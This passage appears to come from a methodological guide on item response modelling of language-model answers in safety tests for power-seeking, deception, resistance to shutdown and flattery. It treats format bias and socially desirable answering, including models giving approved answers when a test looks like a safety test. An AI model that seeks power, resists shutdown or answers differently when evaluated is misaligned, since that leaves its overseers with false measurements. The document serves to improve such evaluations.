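where q_ijk is the observed probability and P_ijk is the one that the formula predicts. An observed probability of 0.7 therefore counts as seven tenths of a choice. The last term comes from the prior and penalises extreme abilities.

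### What the fit achieved

Fei and colleagues held out a fifth of the model–item pairs at a time and predicted which option the model would favour.

| Version | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.707 |
| Without position preferences | 0.706 |
| Without the fallback | 0.705 |
| Without sharpness | 0.704 |
| Ordinary nominal model, fitted to chosen options | 0.670 |
| Ordinary nominal model, fitted to probabilities | 0.657 |

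Removing the position preferences alone gives a loss of about 0.001, which probably understates how much position matters. Removing all three additions together gives a loss of 0.050 (last row), although the three separate losses add up to only 0.006. The additions must therefore account for some of the same effects, so that those left in the model partly compensate for one that is removed. In particular, the fallback preferences are also preferences for positions, so they can capture some of what the position preferences capture.

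The ability estimates had a rank correlation of 0.920 with the scores of 48 models on Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between chatbot answers, compared with 0.866 for raw accuracy. This is good evidence that θ measures something real about ability, but it does not test whether the position preferences are correct. An evaluator of power-seeking would need an outside measure of behaviour to run a comparable check.

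When the formula is applied to propensities, it is better to drop the gate. The gate assumes that a model whose ability is far below an item's difficulty is guessing, but a power-seeking item isn't hard for a model that avoids power. Keeping the gate would automatically give more weight to cautious models' fallback habits. The main utility already predicts that order changes the answer mostly on uncertain items, so the gate isn't needed for that.

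Sharpness is worth keeping, but the analyst can separate it from propensity only if the items differ in how tempting the keyed option is. If every intercept were zero, sharpness and propensity would enter only as the product h_i θ_i, and a mildly power-seeking model with sharp probabilities would look the same as a strongly power-seeking one with flat probabilities. The test therefore needs some items on which most models choose the keyed option and some on which few do.

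### What a single order leaves undetermined

To avoid the extra work of reordering options, Fei and colleagues estimated position preferences from items each shown in only one order. The derivation below, which is not one of their results, shows a limit on what any such fit can estimate.

With one order per item, the option in position k is always the same option. Choose any set of numbers d_k that sum to zero. Add d_k to every model's preference for position k, and subtract it from the intercept of every option printed there:

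a_jk θ_i + (c_jk − d_k) + (φ_ik + d_k) = a_jk θ_i + c_jk + φ_ik

The main utility is unchanged for every model and every item. (If items have different numbers of options, the intercepts may need another constant to sum to zero again, but adding a constant to all of an item's options doesn't change the probabilities.) A pull shared by all models towards the first line is therefore indistinguishable from first options that happen to be attractive.

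Slopes can absorb position preferences too. If the preference for position k rises with θ at a rate e_k, then

(a_jk − e_k) θ_i + c_jk + (φ_ik + e_k θ_i) = a_jk θ_i + c_jk + φ_ik

If the keyed option always comes first in a propensity test, a tendency of power-seeking models to favour the first option would make every item look like a better measure of power-seeking. The main utility can show only how far a model's position preference departs from the straight line relating position preference to θ across the panel, not the line itself.

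Only the gate distinguishes the two calculations. The difficulty b_j depends on the slopes and intercepts but not on φ, so shifting an amount between those parameters and φ changes the gate slightly. An estimate based on this change is fragile, because it relies on the gate having exactly the right form, and the change disappears if κ is zero or the propensity model has no gate. The penalty on θ doesn't help, because θ is the same in both calculations.

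The overall level of sharpness has the same problem. Doubling every h_i and halving all the slopes, intercepts and position preferences leaves the main utility unchanged. Requiring the logarithms of the h_i to average zero fixes this harmlessly.

The choice between position and content matters once the options move. Suppose a model has a content term aθ of 1 on a two-option item whose keyed option came first in the only order tested, and that all models in the panel behave alike in one of two ways:

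| Explanation | Intercept | Pull towards first line | Keyed option first | Keyed option second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared position preference | 0 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| Attractive keyed option | 1 | 0 | 88% | 88% |

The analyst has seen only the first percentage column. Holding out some of the answers would not expose a wrong choice, because the held-out answers come from items printed in the same order.

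Random placement partly solves this problem. If the test writers assigned options to positions at random, the average intercept should be about the same in every position, and the analyst can constrain the averages to be equal. This may work well with tens of thousands of exam questions. With 50 items whose intercepts have a standard deviation of 1, however, the average for each position has a standard error of about 0.14. The assumption is also false if the writers usually put the keyed option first.

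*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) makes a similar point about legal exam questions. The study measured how often three models could pick the right answer when they saw only the options, without the questions. To keep position preference from affecting the result, it placed the right answer in each of the four positions in turn on 400 items. The model with the strongest position preference was not the one that recognised the most answers.

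### Using several orders

The remedy is the arrangement from the previous section, with items printed in several orders and the slopes and intercepts attached to an option's content instead of its position. If option k appears on line p(k, r) in order r, the utility becomes

u_ijkr = h_i (a_jk θ_i + c_jk + φ_i,p(k,r))

The position preferences can now be separated from the intercepts and slopes. Moving an amount d from the position preferences into the intercepts would require c_jk to fall by a different amount each time option k changes lines, but option k has only one intercept. If option k appears on every line, the amounts must all be equal, and since they sum to zero, they must all be zero. The same reasoning applies to the slopes.

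Search-engine researchers have worked out how much reordering is necessary. A user may click a result because it is relevant or because it is at the top of the page. *Identifiability Matters* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proves when these two effects can be separated. The proof uses a graph with one point for each position, where two points are joined if the same document with the same features has appeared in both positions. Relevance can be recovered, up to a scaling factor, if and only if the points form a single connected network.

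Their model multiplies the chance that a user sees a result by the result's relevance, so the logarithm of the product is a sum, like the utility above. As with letters and lines earlier, reversing a four-option item is not enough to determine the position preferences, because it links line 1 only to line 4 and line 2 only to line 3. Moving every option down a line, and the last to the top, links all four lines. Two well-chosen orders are therefore enough to determine the position preferences, although using all four rotations also balances them.

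Chen and colleagues also show that a few deliberate swaps can connect a disconnected data set. An evaluator with a limited budget could therefore rotate the answer order on some items in a choice test and leave the rest in one order. This works only if a model's position preference is the same on both sets of items. The rotated items should include close calls, because choice rates near 0% or 100% carry little information about position.

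Testing with a single option order can hide order effects on individual items even when it barely changes the overall score. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), each item had three options, one of which was that the answer was unknown. Using a single rotation of the options misstated the overall rate of choosing "unknown" by only 0.21 percentage points, but on 7.8% of items, the position of the options determined whether the model answered or abstained.

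### Chosen options or probabilities

A probability contains more information than a single choice. If a model gives the keyed option 55% on one item and 95% on another, that option is its top choice on both, so recording only the choice loses the difference. In *Item Response Scaling Laws*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026) simulated tests of 100 questions and found that probabilities gave reliable item parameters with as few as two respondents, whereas right-or-wrong answers needed 30 to 60 times as many.

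That result depends on the generous assumption that the simulated probabilities follow the response formula with an error of only 0.01. Real models respond to particular items in ways that no formula with one trait predicts. Two language models would not be enough to calibrate a real test or to show how much a bias varies across a population.

*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) combined probabilities and right-or-wrong answers in one fit. In the paper's simulations, adding 50 models with probabilities to 100 models with right-or-wrong answers improved the estimates of the item parameters slightly more than adding 100 more models with right-or-wrong answers. Adding right-or-wrong answers to a sample of probabilities at first made the estimates worse, because every observation had equal weight and the right-or-wrong answers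 were noisier.

The two kinds of data also need to measure the same thing. Takayama and Shimizu compared 22 models that appeared on two leaderboards, one using probabilities and the other using answers generated at temperature zero. The generated answers tended to give higher ability estimates. Much of the gap disappeared when they replaced each set of probabilities with its most likely option. A propensity test would have the same problem, because a model that gives the power-seeking option a probability of 60% on every item scores 60% by its probabilities and 100% by its top choices.

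First-token probabilities can also overstate a preference for the letter A, because some answers begin with the article "A". *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example "A possible answer could be C", where the first token is "A" but the model chooses C. A sample of full answers will show how common this is. For models that reason before answering, the probability of the first token isn't the probability of the final choice, so the evaluator has to sample complete answers. With 20 calls per presentation, the standard error of an estimated probability is at most 0.11.

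In Fei and colleagues' results, the ordinary nominal model did worse with probabilities than with chosen options, both at predicting answers (0.657 against 0.670) and at matching Arena (0.766 against 0.831). The likely reason is that probabilities reveal differences in sharpness, which the ordinary formula has no term for. An analyst who uses probabilities should therefore include h_i.

A loss that treats 0.7 as seven tenths of a choice still gives sensible estimates if the formula predicts the average response correctly, but it isn't a true likelihood, so the standard errors also need attention. Takayama and Shimizu calculate them from the observed variation in different models' contributions to the fit. In their simulations, resampling whole models with replacement and refitting each time gave similar standard errors.

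### Few models and many items

Educational testers usually have thousands of pupils and perhaps a hundred questions, whereas evaluators of language models have many questions and few models. Fei and colleagues' items have 5.8 options on average, so there are about 304,000 item parameters to estimate, with answers from at most 189 models for each item.

In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, the error in the item parameters fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of models, and the error in the abilities fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of items. To halve the error in an item's slope, an evaluator therefore needs four times as many models, and adding items does not make up for having too few.

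*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested four estimation methods under 18,000 simulated conditions based on six benchmarks. The classical methods could become too slow to run on large benchmarks. The faster methods could give unreliable rankings and item parameters when the panel of models was small or the models' abilities were not normally distributed, as happens when models form clusters.

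Small panels make slope estimates especially unreliable. If an item divides the models perfectly, the best-fitting curve is a vertical step and the estimated slope grows without limit. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves, picked the 25 items with the steepest slopes in one half, and refitted them on the other. On AdvBench, the items kept only 28% of their slope. With a prior that penalized extreme slopes and intercepts, they kept 68%. On HarmBench, the prior raised the figure from 38% to 76%.

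A prior can also determine an estimate when the data contain little information about it. *OpenGameEval* (2026) fits a two-parameter model to 13 models that attempted 84 game-programming tasks 16 times each. When the analysts made the priors on the task parameters much wider, the median slope fell from 1.96 to 0.42, but the order of the tasks hardly changed. Under either set of priors, six of the twelve steepest slopes belonged to tasks that no model had solved, for which the data provide almost no information.

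This is common in propensity tests, because well-trained models may never choose the keyed option on some items. Those items still help show that the propensity is low, but their slopes are not evidence that the items measure it well. The analyst should also refit with wider priors before reporting that one dimension has a larger slope or variance than another.

For the format dimensions, the shortage of models is less serious in one respect. Each language model's position and label preferences affect all its answers, so 800 calls can measure them well even if each item's parameters are uncertain. A hierarchical model helps further by treating the preferences as draws from a population:

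φ_ip = μ_p + deviation of model i

The fit pulls the estimate for a model with few answers towards the average, μ_p. If each item is shown in only one order, the data cannot determine μ_p.

Correlations between dimensions remain hard to estimate. Even with perfect measurement of every model, a panel of 56 unrelated models gives a 95% interval of about ±0.26 around a correlation of zero, and a panel of 13 gives about ±0.55. More items or calls would not narrow these intervals.

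### Related models and repeated calls

The models in a panel are usually related. In *OpenGameEval*, about 79% of the variance in estimated ability was between four families (Claude, Gemini, GPT and GLM) and 21% was within them. Randomly shuffling the family labels reduced the between-family share to 25%, so small groups alone can't explain the result.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models agree more often on wrong answers if they share a developer or base architecture or are similar in size. Two Llama models, one built from a close relative of the other, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. Counting them as two respondents adds hardly any information about the population.

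*Hidden Clones* (2026) estimates that 17 vision-language models carry the information of fewer than three independent voters. That figure overstates the problem for an item response model, because models succeed and fail together partly because some questions are easier than others, and the item parameters account for that. It is more relevant to compare related pairs of models, whose results correlated at 0.67, with unrelated pairs, whose results correlated at 0.53.

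Family structure can reduce the precision with which a panel of models estimates the average level of a trait. If 56 models fall into eight families of seven, and 70% of the variance in the trait lies between families, the estimate is roughly as precise as one from 56 / (1 + 6 × 0.7), or about 11, unrelated models.

*OpenGameEval* splits each model's ability into a part shared with its family and a part of its own. An analyst can do the same for every dimension, and should let the split differ across dimensions. Format preferences may follow family lines less closely than abilities do, since Llama 2 7B did best when the correct answer was under one letter and its chat version did best when it was under another. With only four or five families, though, any estimate of the variation between families will be imprecise.

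Refitting without some of the language models is a useful check if the analyst leaves out whole families. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) reports that item difficulties stayed stable when a response model was refitted 12 times, each time without one of its 12 language models. This rules out dependence on a single unusual model. It is weaker evidence that 12 models are enough, because any two refits share ten models, and models from the same family as the omitted one may remain.

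Takayama and Shimizu point out that asking a fixed model again can reduce the noise in its answers but adds no new respondent. The plan described earlier, with 800 calls to each of 56 models, produces 44,800 answers from 56 respondents. If the analyst enters each call or option order as a separate respondent, the standard errors will be far too small.

A subtler version of this mistake is to ignore the item-specific preferences mentioned earlier. If a model is unusually willing to take over a budget, that willingness will affect its answers in all 16 presentations of the budget item. A formula without a term for it treats the 16 answers as separate pieces of evidence about power-seeking in general. The evaluator can fix this by adding a term for each combination of model and item, shared by all presentations of that item. If these item-specific preferences have a standard deviation of 1 and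 the slopes are 1, a test of 50 items can't estimate a model's propensity more precisely than about ±0.14 (one standard error), however many calls the evaluator makes.

### Software and simulated data

*Estimation of Response Styles Using the Multidimensional Nominal Response Model* provides code for flexMIRT, Mplus and the R package mirt. In mirt, the analyst gives each item a table of scoring values, with a row for each option and a column for each dimension. Mplus always sets the last category's slopes to zero, so the analyst needs extra constraints to recover the intended scores. The usual estimation method suits models with two or three dimensions, and other algorithms are better for models with more.

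These programs were designed for questionnaires in which an item looks the same to everyone. With each presentation entered as a separate item, as described earlier, a test of 50 items in 16 presentations would need 800 entries and a long list of constraints. Writing the formula directly in a general Bayesian program such as numpyro, which *OpenGameEval* uses, is often easier. The data then need only one row per answer, recording the model, its family, the item, the chosen option, and each option's line, letter and verdict.

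The tutorial suggests rerunning the fit from different starting values. If the solution changes, the data may not determine the parameters. This check is particularly important for position preferences estimated from a single answer order. An optimiser tends not to move in directions that leave the loss unchanged, so repeated runs from the same starting point can give nearly identical estimates that the data don't support.

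Simulated data provide a stronger test because the analyst knows the true parameter values. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) describes the standard procedure, which is to generate new answers from the fitted model, fit the model again to those answers, and compare the recovered parameters with the originals. It reports the results for the graders' abilities and the difficulty of the responses, after matching the mean and standard deviation of the recovered values to those of the originals.

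In a study of format bias, rescaling the estimates to match the simulated values would hide an important error. If the fit doubled the spread of power-seeking across the panel, rescaling would correct the spread and make the recovery look perfect. The analyst should compare the estimated variances and correlations with the simulated ones without rescaling, and check the position, label and agreement dimensions as well as the trait. The simulated panel also needs the same number of models, the same families and the same printed orders as the real one.

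Simulating panels that differ from the fitted one is a useful check on the analysis. In one panel, all the models could have the same propensity for power-seeking and differ only in their bias towards A. The estimated trait variance should then be close to zero. If the analysis instead finds substantial differences in power-seeking, a similar result from the real panel can't be trusted. In another panel, the models could differ in power-seeking and have no format bias, to check that the format dimensions don't absorb a real propensity.

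## Checking whether a shared factor survives the format controls

Tests of power-seeking, deception, resistance to shutdown, flattery and risk-taking can yield one strong factor even if the language models differ only in their bias towards a particular answer letter. An evaluator who finds such a factor needs to check how much of it remains after adding position, label and agreement dimensions to the response model.

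### Four models to compare

The analyst fits four response models to the same answers:

1. separate traits only, with one propensity per test and no correlation between them
2. separate traits plus the format dimensions
3. separate traits plus a shared factor, without format dimensions
4. separate traits plus a shared factor and the format dimensions

The analyst should test whether adding a shared factor improves the fit, first without the format dimensions and then with them. Comparing only the simplest model with the fullest one is misleading, because the fullest will fit better even if the format dimensions account for all of the improvement.

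| Without format dimensions | With format dimensions | What the pattern supports |
|---|---|---|
| Shared factor improves fit | Improves fit, with similar slopes | The factor doesn't come from the format effects in the model |
| Improves fit | Improves fit, with smaller slopes | Format bias produced part of the factor |
| Improves fit | No improvement | Format bias explains the factor, or the panel is too small to detect the rest |
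| No improvement | Improves fit | Format bias was hiding a real association |
| No improvement | No improvement | The data give no evidence of a shared factor |

The fourth pattern can occur when the keyed option is usually A in one test and B in another. A letter bias then pushes the two scores in opposite directions and can cancel a real positive correlation.

In a fully balanced design, adding the format dimensions may hardly change the slopes, even though it greatly improves the prediction of individual answers. This is a good result, because the biases had already cancelled out of the propensity estimates. Comparing the slopes with and without the format dimensions matters most for suites that are only partly balanced, as most existing ones are.

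A shared factor is also a restrictive hypothesis, because with five tests it has to reproduce ten correlations from only five slopes. The analyst can check this by comparing its fit with that of a model that includes the format dimensions but leaves all ten correlations free. With three tests the check is uninformative, because three slopes can reproduce almost any three positive correlations exactly.

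### An invented example

Suppose five tests have ten items each. In every test, the keyed option comes first in eight items and means "yes" in eight, and no item is an exception to both. Across models, the pull towards the first option and the pull towards "yes" each have a standard deviation of 1 on the log-odds scale. Each model's pulls are the same in every test, and the two pulls are unrelated to each other or to any propensity. The test-specific part of each propensity also has a standard deviation of 1.

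With an eight-to-two split, 0.6 of each pull remains in a test's average log-odds, so each pull adds 0.36 to the covariance between any two tests. The table gives the slopes on the shared factor that best fit the resulting covariances, ignoring sampling error. All the figures are invented.

| Test | No format dimensions | Position added | Position and agreement added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
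| Deception | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Resistance to shutdown | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Flattery | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Risk-taking | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0 |

An evaluator who left out the format dimensions would report a general disposition behind all five behaviours. When they are included, flattery and risk-taking no longer load on the shared factor, and a weaker factor connects the other three tests. It explains 20% of the variance in power-seeking, down from 47%. Adding only the position dimension would have left flattery and risk-taking with substantial slopes, so the analyst needs to include every format effect that the design can separate.

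A real panel might not detect the factor that remains, because the true correlation between power-seeking and resistance to shutdown in this example is 0.20, within the ±0.26 margin for a panel of 56 unrelated models. If the shared factor no longer improves the fit, the evaluator should therefore report the interval for its slopes and not just conclude that the factor was an artefact.

### Predicting answers in new layouts

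Response models should also predict answers that the analyst left out of the fit. Leaving out whole layouts is better than leaving out randomly chosen answers.

In the earlier two-option item, a language model chose the keyed option 90%, 73%, 45% and 20% of the time across four layouts. If the analyst fits only the first three, a response model with no format dimensions predicts their average, 69%, for the fourth, because it gives every layout the same probability. A response model with additive position and label dimensions correctly predicts 20%.

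New layouts test the format dimensions but provide little evidence about the shared factor. To test the factor, the analyst can hide some models' answers to the deception test and predict them from the same models' answers to the other four tests. If the traits are unrelated, those answers won't improve the predictions. A real shared factor should improve them, but so would a letter bias common to all five tests. The deception test should therefore have its keyed option mostly under the opposite letter from the other four, so that a factor made of letter bias would predict in the wrong direction.

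Another check is whether a model gets the same trait score from different layouts, which psychologists call measurement invariance. The analyst could estimate power-seeking once from the items with letters and once from the same items with numerals, holding the slopes and intercepts equal. Each set has to be balanced on its own, or the scores will still contain position bias. A high correlation between the two sets of scores isn't enough, because if every model scored one unit higher with letters, the correlation would be perfect even though the measured level of power-seeking depended on the labels. The slopes on the shared factor should also agree between the two sets.

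### What AIC and BIC can decide

Analysts often choose between response models with the BIC or the similar Akaike information criterion (AIC). For a response model with likelihood L and k parameters,

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here n is the number of respondents, and the lowest value wins. The BIC has the heavier penalty whenever n is 8 or more.

In *Distinguishing Between Models for Extreme and Midpoint Response Styles as Opposite Poles*, Schoenmakers, Bolsinova and Tijmstra (2025) tested how often each criterion selects the right number of style dimensions. They simulated answers from 250, 500 or 1,000 people to 10 or 20 rating-scale items. Some datasets had no response style, some had one dimension running from midpoint to extreme responding, and some had a separate dimension for each.

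| Styles in the simulated answers | BIC correct | AIC correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 92% |
| One dimension | At least 99% | At least 99% |
| Two dimensions | 64–69% | 92–94% |

When the BIC was wrong, it chose too few dimensions. It almost never detected both styles when they were weak or moderate and negatively correlated, and the AIC often failed then too. Schoenmakers and colleagues suggest using the BIC to decide whether there is any response style, and then the AIC to decide between one dimension and two. An evaluator of language models could use the BIC to decide whether position matters, and then the AIC to choose between one top-to-bottom dimension and a separate preference for each line. A false alarm is the main danger when testing for the shared factor, so it is more prudent to require the BIC's support there as well.

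A relation between traits can persist even when adding style dimensions greatly improves the model's fit. Schoenmakers and colleagues also analysed the answers of 28,925 Spanish pupils to questions about assertiveness and curiosity. Adding two style dimensions lowered the AIC from 739,588 to 710,442, but the correlation between the two traits only fell from .26 to .21. The analyst therefore has to look at the shared factor's slopes as well as the fit criteria.

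These results are hard to apply to a panel of 56 language models, which is less than a quarter of the smallest simulated sample. The BIC penalty per parameter also depends on n. It is about 4.0 if the analyst counts the 56 models, but 10.7 if the software counts the 44,800 separate answers. Counting models is closer to the usual practice in item response modelling, though even 56 is too high because some of the models are related. Evaluators could simulate panels with the same size and family structure as their own to estimate how often each criterion leads to the correct choice.

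### Whether the best model fits well enough

Information criteria only rank the candidate models, and the top-ranked one can still describe the answers poorly. A test of absolute fit compares the response model's predictions with the data directly. Comparing every possible pattern of answers is impractical, since twelve five-option items have more than 244 million patterns. Limited-information tests instead compare the predicted and observed frequencies of single answers and pairs of answers.

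*A Comparison of Limited-Information Test Statistics for a Response Style MIRT Model* (Starr, Falk and colleagues, 2020) evaluates three such statistics on simulated data from 500 or 1,000 respondents answering twelve five-option items. M2 uses the frequency of every option and every pair of options. C2 keeps the frequencies of single options but reduces each pair of items to the average product of their category numbers. M2* treats pairs the same way as C2 and also reduces each item to its average category number.

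M2* almost never detected a missing style dimension. C2 detected omitted extreme responding in nearly every sample when the style and trait slopes were both strong, but it often missed weaker styles. With 1,000 respondents and weak slopes on both trait and style, C2 detected the omission 11% of the time and M2 83% of the time. When the fitted model contained the wrong style, C2 detected the error at most 18% of the time. M2's false-alarm rate reached 10–11%, instead of the intended 5%, when trait slopes were strong and there were 500 respondents.

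Starr and colleagues recommend reporting both M2 and C2, because earlier work found C2 better at detecting missing content dimensions. M2 is more natural for choice items with more than two unordered options, since actions such as "ask the manager" have no category numbers to multiply. With two options, the three tests use the same information.

They also warn against relying on the RMSEA, a misfit index where lower is better. Its average stayed low in their simulations even when a style dimension was missing, and the version based on C2 has no agreed cutoff.

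A panel of 56 language models is too small for any of these tests to be dependable, because two four-option items have 16 possible pairs of answers, an average of 3.5 models per pair. A more practical check is to simulate many sets of answers from the fitted response model and compare them with the real ones on each language model's flip rate, its letter counts and the correlations between tests. If the real flip rates are much higher than the simulated ones, the format dimensions don't account for all the flips.

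### When a method dimension takes in real substance

A response model could also remove too much. Adams, Bolt and colleagues (2019), in *Using Multidimensional IRT to Evaluate How Response Styles Impact Measurement*, observe that multidimensional models often have difficulty separating response styles from the trait the test is meant to measure.

For language models, the clearest risk is that an analyst will discard the agreement dimension as noise and miss a disposition to defer. A model that goes along with whatever its user proposes will say yes to both "Should the assistant take over the budget?" and "Should the assistant stay out of the budget?" The formula assigns this pattern to the agreement dimension, which is correct if the aim is to measure a preference for power. But readiness to go along with any proposal could matter a great deal in an AI agent, and it might be what connects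 flattery with deception on a user's behalf.

The objection is much weaker for position and label preferences, since it is hard to see what disposition of interest would make a model favour the first option listed in every order. The evaluator should report the agreement dimension and its correlation with each propensity, rather than only subtracting it. To test whether agreement reflects deference, the evaluator can attribute the same proposal to the user in some items and to nobody in others. A habit of affirming should appear in both kinds of item, but deference should produce more agreement when the proposal is the user's.

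A style dimension can also absorb trait variance when no response style exists. Merhof, Böhm and Meiser (2023), in *Separation of Traits and Extreme Response Style in IRTree Models*, call this a mimicry effect. They simulated answers that depended only on a trait, then fitted a decision tree in which the trait determined whether a person agreed or disagreed and a response style determined how extreme the answer was. When agreement and disagreement were equally common, the trait's influence on extremeness cancelled out between the two sides. When most answers fell on one side, it did not cancel out, and the fitted model included a response style that varied between people and correlated with the trait. The effect grew as the answers became more lopsided. Letting the trait influence every step of the tree counteracted the effect.

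Propensity tests are often lopsided because well-trained models reject the keyed option on most items. The additive formula is partly protected from this imbalance, since its content term can influence every choice and the position scores change while the content stays the same. The agreement dimension is less protected because two opposite wordings of a question are never perfect opposites.

Adams and colleagues consider two design remedies. One is the anchoring vignette, a fixed description that all respondents rate, so that differences in their ratings reflect how they use the scale more than their own traits. The other is a set of items on varied subjects. The equivalent for language models would be choices unrelated to power, such as which of two equally good file names to give a report. The analyst could estimate position and label preferences from these items alone, then apply the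 estimates to the power-seeking test. In *Multidimensional Modeling of Traits and Response Styles*, people's trait estimates hardly changed when researchers used varied items to measure extreme responding. A language model's biases may differ between file names and dilemmas, however, so the evaluator needs to check that the position and label estimates predict order effects on the real test.

### Better fit from a wrong model

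Adding dimensions to a response model nearly always improves its fit, even when they represent nothing real. Seitz, Spengler and Meiser (2025) tested this risk for a faking dimension in *What If Applicants Fake Their Responses?* When the simulated answers contained no faking, the fitted dimension still had slightly positive slopes and small positive correlations with the traits. Model selection by AIC still excluded the unnecessary dimension in at least 95% of samples, and selection by BIC did so in at least 99%. Both always kept the dimension when faking was present.

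This is reassuring, but one of the candidate models in these simulations was always exactly right. No formula will be exactly right for real language models, so a format dimension may improve the fit by making up for something else the formula omits, such as differences in how language models react to long options. To help detect this, the analyst can add a placebo dimension by scoring the options on an irrelevant feature, such as whether the text has an even number of letters, and fitting it like any other format effect. If the placebo improves predictions for new layouts about as much as the position dimension does, neither improvement is much evidence of a real format effect.

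A single style dimension also fails if the bias changes direction with the format. Suppose a model has a pull of +1 towards the first option when it answers with letters and −1 when it answers yes or no. A position dimension shared by both formats averages these to almost zero. If the keyed option comes first in eight items out of ten, the analysis then overestimates the model's propensity by 0.6 on the letter tests and underestimates it by 0.6 on the yes/no tests. Across a panel of such models, this would look like a trade-off between two kinds of behaviour. Fitting a separate position dimension for each answer format avoids this error.

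### Socially desirable answers

Changing the order, letters or wording does not remove socially desirable responding, the tendency to give answers that other people would approve of, because this tendency depends on an option's content, wherever the option appears. In a safety suite, the option that counts toward the measured trait is usually the one that sounds worse. A model that tends to pick the approved answer will therefore score low on power-seeking, deception and resistance to shutdown, and those scores will form a shared factor that passes every format control.

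In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) measured how far nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could shift a personality profile in the desirable direction. Each model played 50 invented people with known levels of five personality traits. It answered once when told to be honest and once when told to make the best possible impression. The 60 statements appeared in two formats: singly, with the model rating each on a seven-point scale, and in 30 pairs, with the model indicating which statement was more accurate and by how much.

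GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the desirability of each statement on a nine-point scale. Okada and colleagues then paired statements about different traits whose ratings differed by at most 0.18, so that the tested models could not choose the better-sounding one. The instruction to impress produced a significant shift in all 45 combinations of model and trait when the tested models rated statements separately, but in only 4 of 45 when they chose between matched statements.

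The pairs were somewhat worse at recovering the known personalities, though most models' scores still correlated with the true levels at 0.50 or more. Having 30 answers instead of 60 may explain part of that loss, and possibly part of the reduction in faking, since noisier scores make standardised shifts smaller. Because the models were told to impress, the experiment doesn't show how much they do so by default. It is good evidence that the rating format is easy to distort and that matching removes most of the distortion.

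An evaluator could match options in the same way. "Take over the budget" sounds worse than "ask the manager", but taking over the budget so that suppliers get paid may sound about as good as holding all payments until the manager returns. However, matched items can only test forms of power-seeking that have a respectable justification, because blatant forms are inherently undesirable.

### Modelling faking as a dimension

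Seitz and colleagues kept the ordinary rating format and added faking to the response model. They asked 63 people to rate how desirable each answer to each item would look in an application to a bank, and used the average ratings as scores for the faking dimension. For some items the most desirable answer was in the middle of the scale, which helped to separate faking from the traits. They then fitted the model to 3,046 real applicants who had taken a 48-item personality test. Their sequence of models resembles the one for a shared factor:

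| Dimensions in the model | AIC | Average correlation between the five traits |
|---|---|---|
| Traits only | 415,794 | .65 |
| Traits, extreme responding | 405,030 | .45 |
| Traits, extreme and midpoint responding | 404,130 | .46 |
| Traits, both styles, faking | 402,688 | .19 |

Adding the faking dimension improved the AIC much less than adding extreme responding did, but it reduced the correlations between traits more. A researcher who had controlled only for response styles would have concluded that a sizeable general factor survived the controls.

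Faking may not explain the whole reduction. The faking dimension correlated positively with all five traits, from .26 to .58, so it may have absorbed some real association between them. Seitz and colleagues have outside evidence that it captures at least some faking. They applied the fitted model to 365 employees who took the same test with little at stake, and compared them with the 546 applicants who were eventually hired. The applicants scored one standard deviation higher on faking and no differently on the two response styles. The trait differences between the groups became smaller, although most remained.

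The same approach would often fail on a safety suite. Seitz and colleagues point out that faking can't be separated from a trait if desirability always rises with the trait. If the power-seeking option is the less desirable one in every item, the desirability scores are the content scores with the sign reversed, and no analysis can distinguish a model that dislikes power from one that gives approved answers. The suite needs some items on which the keyed option is at least as desirable as the alternative.

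Changing the stakes is another way to tell them apart. *Accounting for response styles in rating data using IRT and IRTree models* notes that socially desirable answering varies with what is at stake, whereas midpoint and extreme responding are tied to the rating format. An evaluator can present the same items with and without signs that they belong to a safety test. If the models' scores on the shared factor change with those signs, the factor includes some socially desirable answering.

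### Coherent answers and actual behaviour

A factor could survive all of these checks and still describe only how models answer questionnaires. Contreras (2026) tested this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, using items about behaviours typical of language models, such as refusing too readily or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered 300 items 30 times. The 240 items that were direct statements gave five factors: responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity.

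These factors were highly reliable by the usual standards, with reliability of at least .93, and they reappeared almost unchanged when Contreras split the runs in half. They also stayed mostly the same when each developer's models were left out in turn, except that verbosity changed considerably without OpenAI's. But the absolute fit of the five-factor model was poor, with a comparative fit index of .65, where values above .90 or .95 usually count as good.

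Contreras then collected 2,500 free-text responses to 20 ordinary requests and had 151 people rate a sample of them on the same five qualities. The models' self-descriptions correlated with the human ratings at .09 on average, with an interval from −.07 to .18. Guardedness is the most informative case because people's ratings distinguished cautious from incautious models fairly reliably, yet the models' own answers correlated with those ratings at −.14. The correlation for deference was −.10. For verbosity it was .40, but the interval included zero and self-reported verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote.

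With 25 models, the intervals for single factors are wide, so self-description and behaviour could still be moderately related for deference or boldness. The behaviour measure also used only four requests per factor. The average result is still strong evidence against treating a reliable self-description as a measure of behaviour.

Choice items that ask for a decision might reflect behaviour better than statements beginning "I tend to". Contreras's other 60 items were four-option scenarios about the same kinds of behaviour, and the models' ranking on them was unrelated to their ranking on the direct statements (average correlation −.07). One format therefore can't substitute for the other, but this result doesn't show which, if either, is closer to behaviour. Huang's moral dilemmas were more encouraging, with free-text decisions agreeing well with ratings. However, that agreement was across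 dilemmas within each model, so it doesn't test for a shared factor, which would describe differences between models.

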